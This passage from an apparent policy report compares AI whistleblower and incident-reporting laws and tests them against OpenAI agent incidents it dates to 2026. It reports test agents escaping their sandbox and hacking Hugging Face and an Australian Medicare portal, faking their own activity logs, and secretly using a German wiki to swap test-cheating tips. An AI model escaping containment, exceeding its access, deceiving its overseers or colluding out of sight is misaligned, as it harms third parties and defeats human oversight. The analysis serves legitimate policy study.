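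According to Reuters, Senate leaders were discussing another bill in September, part of which would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

Public accounts of the Great American AI Act and Anthropic's draft focus on audits, incident reports and preemption, and leave unclear how employees would be treated. The table compares how each proposal would affect state law.

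| Proposal | Effect on state law | Likely result for an employee in California |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Overrides nothing | Gains a federal claim and keeps her state rights |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Overrides laws on how models are built for three years | May have no breach of SB 53 left to report |
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan is rewriting it | Overrides only weaker laws | Probably keeps SB 53's protections, unless the federal ones are stronger |
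| Anthropic's October draft | Overrides some laws, including SB 53 | May lose SB 53's protection for warnings of danger |

The effect on SB 53 would depend on how Congress worded the override, because the law's duties on companies are in one part of California's code and its whistleblower protections are in another. If Congress overrode only the duties, Ana would still be protected when warning the attorney general of a catastrophic risk, but neither she nor Luis could report a broken safety framework as a violation of state law. If it overrode the whole Act, she would also lose SB 53's protection for warning of a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 apply to all employers and do not regulate how anyone builds a model, so they would probably survive either way.

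Passing S. 1792 alongside a preemption bill would restore much of the whistleblower protection lost to preemption. Companies' new federal duties would replace the state ones, and S. 1792 would protect employees who report breaches of those duties, because it covers violations of any federal law related to AI. If Congress passed preemption first and left whistleblower protection for later, an employee in California could lose state protection without gaining any federal protection.

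## OpenAI's 2026 security incidents tested against each law

SB 53's whistleblower protections have not yet led to a public court case, and S. 1792 is still a bill, so the closest available test is to apply them to real events. In two OpenAI incidents in the summer of 2026, agents being tested entered another organisation's computer systems. The public record shows fairly precisely when people at OpenAI found out about each one.

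### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in a closed environment and without the safeguards its products have. Agents looking for the answers to the test got onto the internet and then into the servers of Hugging Face, where they took credentials and four private code repositories. OpenAI set out the chronology in a technical report on 26 August:

- About 26 May: agents reach the internet, which the test environment was supposed to prevent. An internal team notices.
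- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
- 5 July: responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They shut it down, and hacking tests resume on 7 July.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the breach. It has told the police but does not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
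- 19 and 20 July: another alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and it contacts the company.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and everyone else the next day. The delay came earlier. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July how the agents were communicating, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack itself before 20 July, but some staff had by then known for eight weeks that agents were getting out.

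### The Medicare portal

The second incident began with a research question about medical spending in Australia. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer. It read non-public files, including aggregate statistics and file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November to reconstruct the response to the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff opened the email on 11 September, confirmed the fault on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the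 portal offline. The prime minister's office was told on 19 September, and the public later that month.

While Australian officials were still investigating, their agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. His motive was reasonable, since a fault is easier to exploit once people know about it, but the case shows that reporting a fault to a government does not guarantee that the public will learn of it.

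### Proven delay and alleged concealment

OpenAI does not dispute that it took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already documented. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it was "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated this explanation at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he apologised, saying, "Our response here was not good enough", and that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

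The explanation is plausible for a delay of a few days but weaker for a month, because OpenAI's email only needed to describe the fault and offer help, and Services Australia took five days to confirm the fault. OpenAI also published its long report on Hugging Face during those 29 days.

Still, the delay is not evidence that OpenAI meant to hide the breach permanently, since the company eventually disclosed it to Australia by email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

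The allegation of concealment concerns a third incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months to swap tips on cheating in tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this does not fully address the claim about executives. It also blamed the lack of a clear industry standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

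If the employees are right, managers knew and discouraged people from speaking, which is concealment in the ordinary sense. The evidence so far consists of anonymous testimony and a partial denial. California's lawsuit makes the related claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, but no court has ruled on it.

### Was either event a critical safety incident?

Suppose Ana is one of the responders to the 27 June alert, and she thinks the run should stop. In August she helps document the Medicare breach and thinks OpenAI should tell Australia at once. What could she have reported?

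If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report either event, any employee could have reported the company for not doing so. But Jonathan Snow of the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm that did not happen. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but that is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and nobody died or was injured.

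The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, is harder to decide. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The Act excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed this test to provoke hacking, and it is arguable whether the exclusion also covers faking logs. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is harder to establish. A court would probably agree with the state, though Ana could reasonably have thought otherwise. The Medicare breach fits the definition less well, since it injured nobody and no deception of this kind has come to light.

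Anyone can report a critical safety incident to OES. The reporting mechanism, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for the reasons the event qualifies, so a person who has seen a near miss has few to give.

### Was there a catastrophic risk?

SB 53 could protect Ana, as a covered employee, for warning of a catastrophic risk even if no law was broken. The agents' behaviour fits much of the definition, since they evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in lost property, and the agents hacked a software company. To meet that threshold, she would have to argue that they could as easily have entered a hospital network or a power company.

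That argument was stronger on 5 July than on 27 June, because by then she would have known that the agents could seize an administrator's powers, but it is still a forecast about a different target. The argument hardly works for the Medicare breach, because the agent read statistics on a portal that held no patient records.

### Was OpenAI breaking any law?

Most American disclosure laws would not have applied. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that federal law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but OpenAI was privately owned. State data-breach laws protect certain personal information, and the Medicare files apparently contained none.

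Ana might have been better protected if she had reported the hacking itself. Merken and Scarcella note that prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its AI system to commit a crime. Agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, although it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time. If Ana knew about this and the company then let the tests continue, she would have had some cause to suspect a violation of computer crime law, and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code might have protected her. The Australian breach helps her less because section 1102.5 does not cover violations of foreign law.

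A possible breach of SB 53 emerged in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. If that is correct, any OpenAI employee could have reported the omission, but such a report would have concerned the missing assessments and might not have mentioned either intrusion.

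OpenAI may have had a duty to report the incidents in Europe. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the wiki incident, which suggests that it thought the duty might apply. The Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, was also involved. The whistleblower directive has covered the AI Act only since 2 August, so a whistleblower's report in June would have needed some other basis for protection, such as EU law on network security.

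### Was there a substantial and specific danger?

Section 740 and S. 1792 both protect warnings of such a danger. Under the Chambers test, how likely the harm was and how soon it might come would both count in favour of a warning from Ana on 27 June. She would have been describing behaviour observed in a test that was still running, and the attack came two weeks later.

Ana might fail to show that the danger was serious enough. Stolen code and credentials harm a company, but neither New York's law nor S. 1792 specifies whether that endangers public safety. Ana could reply that many other organisations download software from Hugging Face, so tampering there might spread. In July the agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached its live systems. S. 1792 would also count a danger to national security, and it covers security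 lapses that could let outsiders acquire advanced AI. On 19 July agents may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to internet traffic, but it is unclear whether anyone could have reached a model that way.

The bill's condition that the company must have failed to "appropriately respond" would matter here. Ana would cite the advice to let the run continue, and OpenAI would cite its shutdown of the server eight days later. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch use the same attack to argue for the bill, writing that existing law leaves unclear whether an employee who foresaw the breakout and warned a government body would have been protected.

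Ana could lose an otherwise good claim over Medicare because of whom she told. SB 53, section 740 and S. 1792 are written for disclosures to American recipients, and none clearly protects an employee who tells Services Australia directly. Ana would be safer telling her manager or an American official, but she would then be relying on someone else to tell Services Australia.

### The results side by side

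The table assumes that the person works where the law applies and reported honestly to a recipient the law allows. "Contractor" means someone OpenAI pays directly, and "outside evaluator" means someone who works for a separate organisation such as METR. The EU row applies only if EU law governs the working relationship.

| Law and incident | Employee | Contractor | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
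| SB 53, Hugging Face | Uncertain, and only for covered employees: could such an attack foreseeably have reached a catastrophic scale? | No | No |
| SB 53, Medicare | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| Section 740, Hugging Face | Uncertain: did the testing endanger public safety or break hacking law? | Uncertain, for the same reason | Probably not, because the danger came from OpenAI and not her own employer |
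| Section 740, Medicare | Uncertain and weaker: the same doubt, with much less harm | Uncertain and weaker | Probably not |
| EU directive, Hugging Face | Uncertain: does the AI Act or another listed EU law reach models under test? | Uncertain, for the same reason | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| EU directive, Medicare | Uncertain: does the duty to report extend to a breach in Australia? | Uncertain, for the same reason | Uncertain, for the same reason |
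| S. 1792, if enacted, Hugging Face | Uncertain but fairly strong: was the danger to the public serious enough, and was OpenAI's response inadequate? | Uncertain but fairly strong | Uncertain, and only against her own firm |
| S. 1792, if enacted, Medicare | Uncertain and weaker: did reading non-personal files endanger the public? | Uncertain and weaker | Uncertain, and only against her own firm |

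No cell in the table is a plain yes. If an employee had asked a lawyer in June whether she could safely report the escaping agents, the answer under the laws then in force would have been "perhaps". For an outside evaluator in California, it would have been "no". Yet supporters of these laws have this kind of attack in mind.

### Who spoke, and who asked

No insider is publicly known to have reported either incident to an authority. Someone may have done so in confidence, and California will not publish even a count of covered employees' reports until 2027. The nearest known case is the employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki, but no American law discussed here protects disclosures to the press. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, had dealt with METR, which is a private evaluator, not an authority.

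After the Hugging Face attack, two Democratic members of the House, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer, according to Nolan. Ryan promised hearings if his party won the House, which it did in November. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar complaint about dozens of other incidents when he sued. The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also have inquiries. The FTC can act against a company that misrepresents its safety by concealing known weaknesses, so what OpenAI told its customers will matter more to the FTC than what it failed to tell a regulator.

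### What a duty to report would have revealed

Requiring companies to report incidents would spare employees the risk of whistleblowing, provided that the requirement covers the right events. SB 53 would have revealed neither incident. According to a California Assembly analysis, a late amendment in 2025 limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. If loss of control had been reportable without an injury, the date by which OpenAI had to report would have depended on when the reporting period began. The table applies the reporting deadlines of 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act and 15 days in SB 53.

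| When the clock starts | 72 hours | 15 days | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees agents reach the internet | 29 May | 10 June | Told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 27 June: on-call staff let the run continue | 30 June | 12 July | Told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 5 July: responders find the server compromised | 8 July | 20 July | Told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 23 July | 4 August | Told the public on 21 July |
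| 12 August: the Medicare breach is on file | 15 August | 27 August | Told Australia on 10 September |

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published before either deadline would have passed, so a duty that began only when the company understood what had happened would have added nothing. If the duty had begun with the first escape, it could have alerted the state a month before the attack. In the Medicare incident, even the slower deadline would have brought disclosure two weeks sooner.

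Engadget reports that in August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Both incidents would fit that description. A duty to monitor would not by itself require reporting, though Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting in Australia.

Reports to a state office may also never reach the public or the victims. According to CalMatters (2025), the contents of incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests. They go instead to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. Unless a new rule also required OpenAI to notify the victims, Hugging Face and Services Australia could have remained unaware of the incidents after California learned of them.

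Neither reporting duties nor whistleblowers can reveal an incident that nobody has noticed. The Medicare breach went unnoticed in OpenAI's records for up to 54 days, and by October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day searching such records. A law that punished late reports without requiring companies to search would give them a reason to search less.

Incident reports and whistleblower disclosures differ most in what they can reveal about a company's judgement. An incident report on the July server compromise would probably have described the fault and the repair. It would not have had to mention that on-call staff decided on 27 June to let the test continue, or whether anyone objected. The METR and Redwood Research investigators could not supply that information because they had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew. The responders were the people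 who could have told the state in June.
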